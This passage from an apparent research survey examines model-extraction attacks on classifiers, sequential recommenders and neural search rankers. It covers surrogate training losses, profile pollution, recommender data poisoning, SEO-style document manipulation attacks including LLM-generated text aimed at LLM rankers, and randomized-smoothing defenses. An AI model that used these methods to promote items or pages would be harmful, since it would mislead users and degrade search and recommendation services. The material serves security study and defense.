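Papernot and colleagues concluded that there is "no strong correlation between substitute accuracy and transferability". They trained three substitutes for a traffic-sign classifier, and adversarial examples made on the least accurate, at 60.12%, transferred about as well as or better than those made on the other two, both at 71.42%.

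Their own later test, which compared nine copies with different architectures trained on the same digit classifier, suggests otherwise. The accuracies and transfer rates they list have a correlation of 0.88, or 0.81 without the copy that shared the victim's architecture. Nine copies is a small sample, and architecture may affect both accuracy and transfer, but this is better evidence than three copies.

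In a broader comparison, Beetham and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier through copies made by four methods, using PGD with a small ℓ∞ limit of 3/255. DFME is the 2020 data-free method, and DFMS is the method of Sanyal and colleagues.

| Copy | Output used | Copy's accuracy | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual Student | Probabilities | 91.3% | 91.0% | 62.0% |
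| DFMS, refined with Dual Student | Probabilities | 89.4% | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| DFMS | Probabilities | 88.5% | 82.0% | 52.6% |
| DFME | Probabilities | 88.1% | 83.6% | 52.0% |
| DFMS, refined with Dual Student | Top label | 85.1% | 73.1% | 42.5% |
| DFMS | Top label | 79.6% | 72.4% | 40.0% |
| Dual Student | Top label | 78.7% | 62.2% | 33.4% |
| DFME | Top label | 68.4% | 54.7% | 31.5% |

Attacks built on more accurate copies generally transfer better. For all four methods, losing access to the probabilities reduces the success rate proportionally more when the attacker wants a specific label than when any wrong label will do. With Dual Student, for example, success falls by 46% for a specific label and by 32% for any wrong one. Controlling several places in a ranking is a stricter goal, so success might fall even more, but these experiments test only the top label.

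However, a copy's accuracy doesn't determine how useful it is for attacks. Beetham and colleagues also trained a network on the same real images as the victim, without using the victim's outputs. Attacks built on it succeeded only 55.0% of the time when any wrong label counted and 28.3% when the attack had to produce a chosen label, worse than almost every copy in the table. The copies were trained on millions of the victim's outputs, so their gradients probably resembled the victim's more closely.

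Two models can agree without sharing gradients. Suppose a victim's output depends only on the first pixel of an image and its copy's output depends only on the second. If the two pixels are always equal in natural images, the models agree on every natural image. But an attack built on the copy changes only the second pixel, which has no effect on the victim. In real networks, the choice of queries can also reduce transfer with little change in the copy's accuracy. When Papernot and colleagues tripled the step size $\lambda$ in their query procedure, the copy's accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but its transfer rate at one perturbation size fell from 22.35% to 10.82%.

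Agreement with the victim is a more relevant measure than accuracy, but it has the same weakness if experimenters measure it only on natural images. Wang and colleagues argue that a more similar copy makes attacks more successful, and their best copy supports this. It agreed with the victim on 81% to 82% of CIFAR-10 test images, depending on the variant, and attacks built on it succeeded 76.6% of the time. Three copies made by older methods had agreement rates between 75% and 76%, but the success rates of attacks built on them ranged from 57.4% to 63.6%, and the copy with the highest agreement had the lowest success rate.

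The differences in attack success also shrink with larger perturbations. In Beetham and colleagues' tests, success approached 100% at higher perturbation limits, so a rough copy of the target model may be enough for an attacker who can make visible changes.

### Extracting a recommender

A sequential recommender takes a user's history in order, such as the films they have watched, and ranks the items they might want next. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) copied such systems from their top 100 items, without scores or real user data.

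The attacker first needs plausible user histories. Yue and colleagues submit a random item to the victim recommender as a one-item history, add an item from the returned list, and repeat with the longer history. Because the victim recommends each added item, the histories look like those of real users, which also makes the queries harder to detect.

They generated 5,000 histories of up to 200 films or 50 products for each victim. They counted each history as one query, whatever its length. But the attacker collects a new list at every step, so 5,000 histories of 200 films require about a million lists.

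The loss for training the copy has two parts. Let $s_i$ be the copy's score for the item that the victim ranked in place $i$, and let $n_i$ be its score for a randomly drawn item:

$$L = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\ s_{i+1} - s_i + \lambda_1) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\ n_i - s_i + \lambda_2)$$

The left part keeps the returned items in order, and the right part keeps them above other items. Suppose the victim returns A, B, C and the copy scores them 2.0, 2.5 and 1.0. Their random items score 0.2, 1.2 and 0.4, and the margins are $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$. A should score at least 0.5 above B but scores 0.5 below it, giving a penalty of 1.0. B scores more than 0.5 above C, so that pair adds no penalty, and the left part is 1.0/2 = 0.5. In the right part, only C scores less than 1 above its random item. It falls short by 0.4, so the right part is 0.4/3, or about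 0.13.

In this example the random item with a score of 1.2 outranks C, but the loss does not penalize this error because it compares that item only with B. Drawing new random items during training would make this problem less serious. The margins also impose score gaps that were not in the victim's output. With 100 items and $\lambda_1 = 0.75$, the value used for the film data, the loss reaches zero only if the first item outscores the last by at least 74.25. The attacker makes up this spacing, as with the evenly spaced logits in Zhang and Wu's adversarial distillation.

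Yue and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the victim's top K items that also appear in the copy's top K, in any order. They tested three recommenders, NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec, on film ratings (MovieLens), video games (Steam) and beauty products (Amazon). In the table, each copy has the same architecture as its victim.

| Data | Recommender | Same first item | Shared items in top ten | Shared in top ten, random histories |
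|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | NARM | 57.1% | 74.7% | 60.5% |
| Films | SASRec | 45.4% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Films | BERT4Rec | 33.9% | 59.3% | 48.8% |
| Games | NARM | 74.3% | 72.2% | 64.2% |
| Games | SASRec | 66.8% | 70.2% | 55.6% |
| Games | BERT4Rec | 70.8% | 66.7% | 49.0% |
| Beauty products | NARM | 34.4% | 42.5% | 51.1% |
| Beauty products | SASRec | 34.3% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Beauty products | BERT4Rec | 17.8% | 29.1% | 4.3% |

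Histories generated from the victim's own lists were better than random ones in eight of the nine cases. A copy can recommend well without closely matching the victim. The two NARM copies for films put the user's actual next film in the top ten almost equally often (81.2% and 80.9%), although one copy's list shared many more items with the victim's. The test was easy because the actual next film was ranked against only 100 random films.

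These copies are probably too inaccurate for an attack that requires an exact order. Even the best copy of a film recommender ranks a different item first than its victim does 43% of the time, and the top-ten measure ignores order.

The attacker doesn't have to know the victim's architecture. Averaged over victims of all three architectures, copies that used NARM shared 59.7% of the top ten with their victims, compared with 54.8% for SASRec and 47.1% for BERT4Rec. Agreement was lowest for beauty products, where the data are sparse, with 54,542 products and an average of nine entries per user history. Agreement rose when Yue and colleagues removed rarely bought products and inactive users. For SASRec, it went from 65.1% under the mildest filter to 79.1% under the strictest. They attribute this to denser data, but the filter also leaves fewer products to rank, which makes agreement more likely.

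### From the copied recommender to the victim

Yue and colleagues used the copies to promote chosen items. In their profile pollution attack, the attacker adds a few items to the end of a user's history so that the victim model recommends the target item. This requires access to the user's account activity, for example through malware, which is a more serious intrusion than altering one's own photograph.

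Items are discrete, so the attacker can't change them gradually like pixels, but the copy represents each item as a vector of numbers. The attack adds the target to the history as a placeholder and uses the copy's gradient to find how to change this vector to raise the target's score. It then finds the ten real items closest to the changed vector and keeps the one that works best on the copy.

NDCG@10, the measure of success, is 1 for an item ranked first, 0.63 for second, 0.29 for tenth and 0 for any lower rank. For games, the attack raised the average score from 0.070 to 0.381. Popular items were easier to promote. In the film data, the score for the most popular fifth of films rose from about 0.2 to between 0.97 and 0.99, and the score for the least popular fifth rose from under 0.01 to between 0.70 and 0.76. For the least popular games, the score reached only 0.017 in the attack on NARM,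 and the attack on BERT4Rec had no measurable effect.

To see what the copy's imperfections cost, Yue and colleagues also built the attacks directly on the victim. For NARM, the results were:

| Data | Shared items in top ten | Items added to the history | Attack from copy, relative to attack from victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 74.7% | 10 | 94.8% |
| Games | 72.2% | 2 | 66.2% |
| Beauty products | 42.5% | 2 | 55.6% |

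The least faithful copy gave the weakest relative result, but the results for films and games differed by nearly 29 percentage points even though their copies were almost equally faithful. The film attack added more items, which may have made it less sensitive to errors in the copy. The victim model's vulnerability also matters. SASRec was the easiest of the three models to manipulate on beauty products, although only 35.7% of its top ten matched the copy's.

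Yue and colleagues also tried data poisoning, which adds fake users to the training data and takes effect when the victim retrains. The fake histories alternate target items with items that, according to the copy's predictions, are unlikely to be followed by a target. With fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, the targets' average NDCG@10 in the beauty data rose from 0.066 to 0.240. Attacks built on the copy worked about as well as attacks built on the victim itself, so a more faithful copy would have helped little. Yue and colleagues suggest that the method of generating fake users limited the attacks.

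More recent work keeps much of this design. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4MEA*, also assume a top-k list without probabilities and use a loss with the same two aims, but they use large language models for the extraction. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) says that deployed recommenders typically output only top-K rankings, and that attackers get around this by feeding recommendations back as queries and generating better synthetic data. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) cites further variants, including one that needs only a few examples.

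### Language models

A language model ranks every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. A service that returns only text reveals one token from each ranking, so an attacker would have to repeat the query to estimate the rest, and a token with a probability of 0.001 appears only about once in 1,000 tries. Other services also return the most probable alternatives and their probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's interface offered up to 20 alternatives per token for some models, while Anthropic's returned only text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see all the probabilities. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic and the US agencies described in 2026 are relevant mainly because of their scale. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, twice the number of queries that Sanyal and colleagues used to copy a small image classifier from its labels. Query volumes of this size are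 therefore feasible against a commercial service, at least until the provider notices. But the accusations are not evidence that anyone has used a copied language model to falsify a ranking.

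## Surrogates distilled from search rankings

A search engine hides its scores, so an attacker who wants to copy the ranker must learn from its ranked lists alone, as Yue and colleagues did with recommenders. The goal is looser than in an ordered attack, because the attacker wants one document to rise for one query, ideally into the top ten, and the order of the other results doesn't matter. The attacker edits the document, usually a page they own, whereas the image-search attack altered the query.

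In *Order-Disorder*, Liu and colleagues follow the usual surrogate procedure. They train a local ranker on the victim's ranked lists, use it to find a few words that raise a document's score, and add those words to the document. Later work mostly changes how the attacker produces the added text, which determines how closely the surrogate has to match the victim.

### Training on order alone

The usual ways of distilling a ranker train the student to match the teacher's scores. One common loss, Margin-MSE, trains it to reproduce the gap between the teacher's scores for two documents. An attacker who sees only the ranking can't calculate that gap, because three passages scored 9.1, 8.9 and 2.0 appear in the same order as if they had scored 9.1, 2.1 and 2.0. KL divergence has the same problem because computing it requires the teacher's probabilities.

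The list does show which of any two passages scored higher. Liu and colleagues turn this into triples, each consisting of a query, a passage and another passage from further down the list. If the copy gives the higher passage a score of $s_i$ and the lower one $s_j$, their loss amounts to

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right).$$

Other attacks use a hinge loss with a margin of 1, including the one that Chen, He and colleagues (2023) present in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*:

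$$\max(0,\ 1 - s_i + s_j).$$

| Copy's scores for the pair | Loss in *Order-Disorder* | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right order, 3 apart | 0.05 | 0 |
| Right order, 0.5 apart | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Wrong order, 1 apart | 1.31 | 2 |

The hinge loss stops affecting a pair once the gap reaches 1, while the other loss keeps widening the gap, but more and more weakly. Like the margins in the recommender copies, both losses impose a spacing that isn't in the victim's output.

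Liu and colleagues also add a second version of each triple, with the passages swapped and the label reversed, to balance the labels. Their loss depends only on the difference between the passages' scores, so the swapped triple has the same loss as the original and adds no new information for training the copy.

### 406 pairs from one list

Chen and colleagues take the top 29 results for each query. The first can be paired with 28 others, the second with 27 below it, and so on, which gives

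$$\frac{29 \times 28}{2} = 406$$

pairs. With 200 queries, the attacker gets 81,200 training triples. With 6,837 queries, the number used for their largest copy, it is 2,775,822. (The paper's appendix lists the two totals in the wrong order.)

These totals overstate how much the attacker learns. The 28 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 378, because a passage that ranks above the second result also ranks above the third. A complete order of 29 passages carries about 103 bits, not one bit for each of its 406 pairs. The implied pairs are still convenient for training, but pairs from a new query are much more useful.

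The top of the list is also the most useful part for training. Telling the first result from the 900th is easy, and a copy trained on many such pairs may learn little about close decisions. Liu and colleagues compared training on about 400 pairs per query with training on about 1,000, which included more passages from further down the list. They conclude that 400 works better and suspect that the easy pairs caused overfitting. The smaller sets did give the copy higher accuracy on their main test set, but the results for agreement with the victim are mixed. A copy not previously trained on ranking shared 72% to 73% of the victim's top ten with 400 pairs per query, and 74% to 76% with 1,000.

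### How closely the copy follows the victim

Liu and colleagues copied two rankers, one based on BERT-Large and the other on the smaller MiniLM. Both rankers had been trained on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short passages with real queries from the search engine Bing. The copies were trained first on public questions from another collection, Natural Questions, and then on the victims' lists. Agreement is again the share of the victim's top ten that the copy reproduces.

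| | Agreement with BERT-Large | Agreement with MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of BERT-Large | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Copy of MiniLM | 68.6% | 77.0% |

Much of this agreement would occur without imitating the victim. A surrogate trained on a different ranker still shares more than two thirds of the victim's top ten, presumably because competent rankers tend to place the same passages near the top. Training on the victim itself increases the overlap by 8.6 percentage points for MiniLM and only 2.7 for BERT-Large.

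Liu and colleagues give another reference figure, 75.3%, but describe it in two incompatible ways. In one place, it is the agreement between two rankers that differ only in their random seeds. If so, the copy of MiniLM is about as close to its victim as two training runs of one model are to each other. Elsewhere, it is the agreement between BERT-Large and a ranker trained on MS MARCO's public relevance labels. In that case, a ranker that had never seen BERT-Large's output matched it better than any of the copies. The comparison covers only 43 queries, or 430 top-ten places, so small differences mean little.

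### Effects on document ranks

To test the attack, Liu and colleagues took 100 queries and the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each. They used the surrogate to help choose six words to add to each passage. One version of the attack also required the words to be fluent and to fit the passage. As a baseline that needs no surrogate, they put the query itself in front of the passage.

| Victim | Added text | Passages that rose | Reached top 100 | Reached top 20 | Average rise |
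|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Six words, disguised | 93.8% | 21.6% | 7.2% | 417 places |
| BERT-Large | Six words, undisguised | 95.6% | 40.0% | 25.2% | 585 places |
| BERT-Large | The query | 100% | 91.2% | 74.0% | 950 places |
| MiniLM | Six words, disguised | 92.2% | 15.2% | 4.6% | 373 places |
| MiniLM | Six words, undisguised | 97.6% | 33.4% | 17.2% | 557 places |
| MiniLM | The query | 100% | 89.8% | 68.4% | 945 places |

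The paper's introduction reports that the attack raised the rank of nearly 98% of passages and put nearly 40% in the top 100. These figures match the results for versions of the attack without the full disguise, and the two percentages come from different victim models.

Repeating the query was far more effective than any text the copy produced. The argument for using the copy is that its text is harder to notice. Three annotators looked at 50 altered passages per method and judged 70% of the disguised ones normal, compared with 12% of the undisguised ones and 10% of those with the query in front. However, disguising the text roughly halves the number of passages that reach the top 100.

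The disguised attack transferred better to BERT-Large than to MiniLM, although the BERT-Large copy matched its victim less closely. The share of passages that the attack put in the top 100 fell from 25.8% on the MiniLM copy to 15.2% on the real MiniLM, but only from 22.0% to 21.6% for BERT-Large.

Imitation helped in one direct test. Liu and colleagues built the same attack on the ranker trained on MS MARCO's public labels. On the 43 TREC test queries, this ranker's accuracy was close to the copy's, but attacks built on it put only 2.4% of passages in MiniLM's top 50, compared with 10.2% for attacks built on the copy.

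### Fewer queries and the wrong domain

Chen and colleagues tested how much a poor surrogate weakens the attack. Their victim was again a MiniLM ranker, and they compared three surrogates. One trained on the victim's lists for 6,837 queries shared 73.1% of the victim's top ten, and one trained on its lists for 200 queries shared 41.0%. The third, trained on 3.72 million triples from Natural Questions and none of the victim's output, shared 27.3%. BM25, an old formula based on matching words, shared 22.8%.

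The table shows how often four attacks moved a document into the top ten. "Easy" documents started between ranks 51 and 100, and "hard" ones were the five ranked lowest out of 1,000.

| Attack | Documents | 6,837-query copy | 200-query copy | Out-of-domain ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Easy | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| PAT | Easy | 30.6% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| Brittle-BERT | Easy | 81.3% | 33.2% | 43.4% |
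| IDEM | Easy | 87.4% | 74.8% | 65.3% |
| PRADA | Hard | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| PAT | Hard | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Brittle-BERT | Hard | 61.5% | 9.0% | 17.7% |
| IDEM | Hard | 54.3% | 39.6% | 29.1% |

PRADA replaces words with synonyms, while PAT (the disguised attack from *Order-Disorder*) and Brittle-BERT insert a short string of words. All three use the surrogate's gradients to decide what to change, so errors in the surrogate directly affect the changes to the text. IDEM, Chen and colleagues' own method, has a language model write up to 500 sentences that connect the query with the document. It uses the surrogate only to help choose the best sentence and where to insert it.

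This division of labour explains most of the table. On easy documents, IDEM lost 14% of its successes when it used the 200-query copy instead of the full copy, while Brittle-BERT lost 59% and PAT lost 72%. More computation can also make up for a worse copy. With the 200-query copy and 500 sentences to choose from, IDEM succeeded almost as often (74.8%) as with the full copy and 100 sentences (77.9%).

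Brittle-BERT did better with the out-of-domain ranker than with the 200-query copy, even though the copy shared more of the victim's top ten. By a second measure, which gives most of its weight to the first few places, the out-of-domain ranker agreed with the victim more than BM25 did, and the 200-query copy agreed slightly less. But PAT did better with the 200-query copy, so an attacker can't rely on either measure to choose a surrogate. One surrogate also had about 46 times as much training data as the other, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of domain.

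### Copies of a ranker that keeps changing

Search engines add pages, drop pages and retrain their models, so a surrogate goes out of date. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated such changes in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*. They also took on the harder task of raising a document's rank for a whole group of queries on one topic, such as "hiking shoe" and "shoes for running".

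The RELEVANT attack trains its copy of the victim model on coarser information than the other attacks use. On MS MARCO, the copy treats the first result as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant, ignoring the order among those 99. RELEVANT uses reinforcement learning to change the document step by step, and it receives a reward from the copy when the document overtakes a competitor for every query in the group. Whenever the victim changes, the copy trains for one more pass on new lists.

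The victim went through four updates of one kind in each test. The figures are the share of documents that rose in the rankings for all 20 queries in their group.

| Change to the victim | RELEVANT | PAT | Random words from the queries, no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 27.5% | 33.9% |
| New documents added | 37.7% | 21.5% | 31.0% |
| Documents removed | 66.2% | 39.6% | 53.5% |
| Retrained on attacked documents | 19.8% | 9.8% | 9.3% |

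RELEVANT and PAT kept adapting, while the attack with random query words ran only once, yet it still beat PAT in three of the four rows. It lost this advantage only when the victim learned to demote documents that had risen suspiciously fast. RELEVANT also lost more than half of its successes in that case.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of updating the copy, because it didn't include a version of RELEVANT with a frozen copy. The setup also favors the copy, since both it and the victim were BERT models, and RELEVANT trained on the same documents and queries it was tested on. On the second collection, ClueWeb09, PAT scored 36.2% after the victim retrained, against 30.8% for the version of RELEVANT that also inserts words, though Liu and colleagues write that RELEVANT still performs best in changing environments.

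### Attacks that don't need a copy

*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) divides these attacks into "surrogate-aware" and "surrogate-agnostic" ones. A surrogate-aware attack trains a model on the victim's ranked lists. A surrogate-agnostic attack may still use a ranker to judge its text, but it can use any ranker trained on public data and keep the same one when the victim changes.

EMPRA belongs to the second group. It represents each sentence of the document as a vector and moves that vector toward the query or the document that currently ranks first. It then turns the result back into text and uses a ranker to choose the best sentence and position, much as IDEM does. The attacker still needs one query to look up the top result.

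Bigdeli and colleagues tried six rankers for the choosing step, using the same victim and document selection method as Chen and colleagues. Accuracy in the table is MRR@10, which gives 100 points when the first relevant passage ranks first, 50 when it ranks second, and so on down to tenth.

| Ranker that chooses the text | Accuracy | Easy documents in top ten | Hard documents in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
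| Copy from 6,837 queries | 37.0 | 95.6% | 64.9% |
| Copy from 200 queries | 23.0 | 83.1% | 47.5% |
| MPNet, Natural Questions | 19.6 | 85.2% | 47.6% |
| DistilBERT, SQuAD | 16.6 | 84.4% | 45.4% |
| T5, question answering and inference | 18.9 | 82.5% | 46.0% |
| BERT, Natural Questions | 21.0 | 74.3% | 35.1% |

The small copy was no better than most of the generic rankers. DistilBERT was less accurate than BM25, which scored 18.4, but the attack with DistilBERT succeeded on 84.4% of easy documents. The most accurate generic ranker produced the weakest attack. An attacker apparently doesn't need an accurate ranker to identify which of several sentences sounds most relevant to a query.

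The full copy improved on the best generic ranker by 10 percentage points on easy documents and 17 on hard ones. The abstract's figure of "almost 96%" success on easy documents comes from the run with the full copy, although the next sentence states that EMPRA doesn't rely on surrogate models to generate its documents.

They also asked GPT-4 to rewrite each document so that it would rank higher, without using a ranker to check the result. This put 65.0% of easy documents and 28.7% of hard ones in the top ten, about the same as IDEM with the out-of-domain ranker (65.3% and 29.1%). A general language model from 2023 could thus replace both the sentence generator and that surrogate with similar success, although it was free to change the original text, while IDEM only added to it.

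### Training a language model on the victim's reactions

*Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) uses the victim's rankings to train a text generator instead of a copy of the ranker. Its system, CRAFT, first has a language model propose sentences for many documents and records how the victim ranks each altered version. It then trains a second language model on the sentences that worked best. Finally, it trains that model on pairs of sentences, one that got its document into the top ten and one that just missed.

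On MS MARCO, the last stage raised success from 25.6% to 44.5% for easy documents and from 9.2% to 22.2% for hard ones. More feedback also helped. A smaller version of CRAFT succeeded on 11% of easy documents when trained on 40% of the data and on 37% when trained on all of it.

These MS MARCO figures look low compared with those in earlier papers because the test queries were unusually difficult. Of the original 1,000 queries, 875 had produced at least one strong training example, and 800 of those were used for training. The test set consisted of the remaining 75 and the 125 queries that had produced no strong examples. EMPRA's rate was 43.5% on this set and 78.7% on 200 queries from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning Track, a public evaluation where queries were not selected this way.

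For each kind of ranker in the TREC results, the table gives the share of easy documents that reached the top ten.

| Victim | Brittle-BERT | IDEM | EMPRA | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 42.1% | 63.9% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| ELECTRA | 48.3% | 59.6% | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 36.9% | 55.8% | 68.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 16.8% | 31.9% | 49.9% | 53.7% |
| RankZephyr | 3.7% | 23.2% | 32.1% | 41.1% |

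CRAFT was barely ahead of EMPRA for easy documents on MiniLM, the ranker that had supplied its training feedback. Its lead was larger for hard documents, at 56.9% against 44.2%.

The other attacks probably ran with weak surrogates. Their success rates on MiniLM are close to those in earlier papers with the out-of-domain ranker (43.4% for Brittle-BERT, 65.3% for IDEM and 74.3% for EMPRA) and far below their rates with the full copy. If so, they had much less information about the victim than the attack that learned from it directly, which makes EMPRA's near-tie on easy documents more surprising.

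### Rankers built from language models

RankZephyr, the last victim in the table, is a language model with seven billion parameters. The other rankers score each document separately, but RankZephyr reads 20 documents together and writes out a new order for them, then moves up the list by ten places and repeats. A list of 1,000 documents takes 99 such steps. A document that starts at the bottom has to finish in the upper half of the group every time to reach the top ten, so a single unfavorable comparison can keep it out.

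CRAFT put 23.5% of hard TREC documents in RankZephyr's top ten. Some of them probably had fewer places to climb, because a document that MiniLM ranks last may start higher in RankZephyr's ranking. On easy documents, CRAFT succeeded about half as often against RankZephyr as against MiniLM. Brittle-BERT, which inserts strings that usually make no sense to a reader, lost 91% of its successes in the move from MiniLM to RankZephyr.

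Bigdeli and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the greater robustness of language-model rankers. But CRAFT's generator was trained on feedback from MiniLM, so its results on RankZephyr measure transfer from a very different model. An attacker who trained the generator on RankZephyr's own rankings might do much better. The contrast between the methods is more informative, because it shows that fluent text about the topic transfers to a language model fairly well, while text that exploits one ranker's gradients does not. RankZephyr is also small by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger models.

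### Is a distilled copy still necessary?

An attacker who cares only about rank doesn't need a surrogate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, putting the query in front of the document moved 86.9% of easy documents and 47.8% of hard ones into the top ten, close to IDEM's results with the full surrogate. Surrogates matter to attackers who want their changes to go unnoticed, but there is little evidence of how well such attackers succeed. In the human test of IDEM, two annotators looked at 32 documents per method. They judged only 69% of the unaltered documents normal, compared with 78% for one version of IDEM and 64% for the other.

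For inconspicuous text, a full copy of the victim still gives the best results in direct comparisons, but it isn't clear that copying the victim is what helps. Bigdeli and colleagues submitted documents that EMPRA had produced with the full copy of MiniLM to ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa, which the copy had not been trained to imitate. The documents reached the top ten 92.2% and 89.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% on MiniLM. Documents produced with the generic BERT ranker instead of the copy did so 69.3% and 64.5% of the time. So most of what the copy had learned applied equally to other rankers trained on MS MARCO. The copy may have helped mainly because it was trained on the right kind of query and passage.

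If that is right, a surrogate trained on MS MARCO's public labels should do nearly as well without querying the victim. Liu and colleagues' *Order-Disorder* suggests otherwise, since attacks built on such a ranker did much worse, but its method used gradients and so relied on the surrogate's details. EMPRA and IDEM depend much less on the surrogate, and neither paper includes this comparison. For methods of this kind, a surrogate distilled from a few hundred queries has little or no advantage over a generic ranker, while one distilled from several thousand has a moderate advantage.

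CRAFT shows that an attacker can benefit from the victim's rankings without building a surrogate, but only with more access to the victim. According to the paper, the trained generator needs no further contact with the victim. However, the published procedure tries several sentences at several positions in each document and uses a ranker to re-score every version. For the main experiments, the paper names the victim itself as that ranker.

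An attacker can easily get that kind of feedback from a model on their own computer. With a real search engine, they would have to publish each version of the page and wait for the engine to index it. A local ranker can score thousands of unpublished versions in the meantime, so it is worth keeping even if it is generic.

### Fixed candidates and unequal budgets

All these experiments run public rankers on stored collections. For each query, BM25 or a similar method first picks the candidates, usually 1,000, and the attacker alters one of them while the rest stay the same. Even a "hard" document has therefore passed the first stage of the search. Most of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages don't pass this stage for a given query, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works only if the altered document passes it. On the real web, competing pages would also change, and some of their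 owners would be trying to manipulate the rankings too.

The passages are also short, at a few dozen words each, so a new sentence makes up a noticeable part of the ranker's input. Chen and colleagues left longer documents for future work. The topic-oriented attack used full documents, averaging about 408 words in MS MARCO and 796 in ClueWeb09, but rarely brought them near the top. Without any updates to the victim model, 6.5% and 4.7% of them, respectively, reached the top ten from starting positions around 95 to 100.

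The attacks also use unequal amounts of text and computing time. In the tests on TREC 2019, IDEM added about 12 tokens to an easy document on average, CRAFT 20 and EMPRA 27. Adding more text can make a document seem more relevant, although longer sentences reportedly made little difference to IDEM. Computing time varies even more. To alter 5,000 documents on one graphics card, IDEM took 11.3 hours with 100 candidate sentences per document, while Brittle-BERT took nearly 800 hours.

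## Defenses and what they have been shown to stop

A defense that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) note that attackers soon broke many defenses proposed for image classifiers by adapting to them. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every change below a given size, including changes no one has tried. For ranked outputs, the main proofs guarantee that the right answer stays on the list, but not that the list keeps its order.

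### Randomized smoothing

The proofs for images rely on randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and classifies them all with a network. The smoothed classifier returns the k labels that the network predicts most often. Any network can be used, though it usually needs training on noisy images to classify them well.

A small change to the image can shift the votes only slightly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a slightly altered image has a cloud that mostly overlaps with it. If a label has a share $p$ of the votes, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of $R$ can lower that share at most to

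$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the highest share the label can reach. The leading label therefore stays in front for every perturbation smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest shares. This is the certified radius.

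If $\sigma = 0.5$ and agama gets 50% of the votes, with 25% each for frilled lizard and shovel, the certified radius for agama in first place is 0.17.

### Why a longer list is harder to certify

To push agama out of the top two, an attacker has to raise both rivals above it. Checking each rival separately gives the same radius as before, 0.17. At that radius, agama's share could fall to 36.8% and either rival's could rise to 36.8%, but all three can't have 36.8% at once because the total would be 110%. A good proof has to bound the rivals' shares together, since votes for one aren't available to the other.

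Jia and colleagues do this by limiting the rivals' combined share. They take the k strongest rivals of label $l$ and call the t weakest of these $S_t$. If the labels in $S_t$ have a certain combined share, the weakest of them can have at most $1/t$ of it. The certified radius is the value of $R$ that solves

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_l) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) = \min_{1 \le t \le k} \frac{\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{S_t}) + R/\sigma\right)}{t}.$$

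In the example, $t = 2$ gives a radius of 0.215. At that radius, agama can fall to one third of the votes and the rivals together can rise to two thirds, so the weaker rival has at most one third. The joint argument makes the radius 28% larger.

They also prove that this is the largest radius anyone can guarantee without assuming more about the base network. For any larger perturbation, some network has the same vote shares on the original image but drops the label from the top k.

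In practice, the defender has to estimate the vote shares. The experiments ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed for sampling error, so that each certificate holds with at least 99.9% confidence. Because the sample is finite, the defender could certify a top-5 radius of only about 2.3 with $\sigma = 0.5$, even if every copy received the right label. More noise raises that limit but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

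On ImageNet, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and perturbations below an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, the true label was certain to stay first for 46.6% of images, in the top three for 57.8% and in the top five for 62.8%. The other 37.2% aren't necessarily open to attack, because the true label may not have been in the top five before any perturbation for some of them, and the bound may have been too weak for others.

### What the certificate rules out

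The ordered and unordered attacks in earlier sections use target lists that exclude the true label. If a certificate guarantees that the true label stays in the top five, no perturbation below the certified radius can produce such a list of five, whether the attacker has the weights, sends queries or trains a surrogate. The certificate also rules out longer lists, because they would also push the true label out of the top five.

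The top-5 certificate still allows an attacker to put four chosen labels in the first four places, in a chosen order, with the true label fifth. It therefore doesn't protect a system that acts only on the first label, for which the relevant figure is 46.6%.

Jia and colleagues leave certified ranking to future work. Their basic bounds can already certify the order of two labels if those labels' vote shares are used in the formula for the leading label, but the certified radius is tiny when the shares are close. With $\sigma = 0.5$, labels with 5% and 4% of the votes are guaranteed to keep their order only under perturbations of up to 0.026. The radius for a whole ordered list would be limited by its closest pair.

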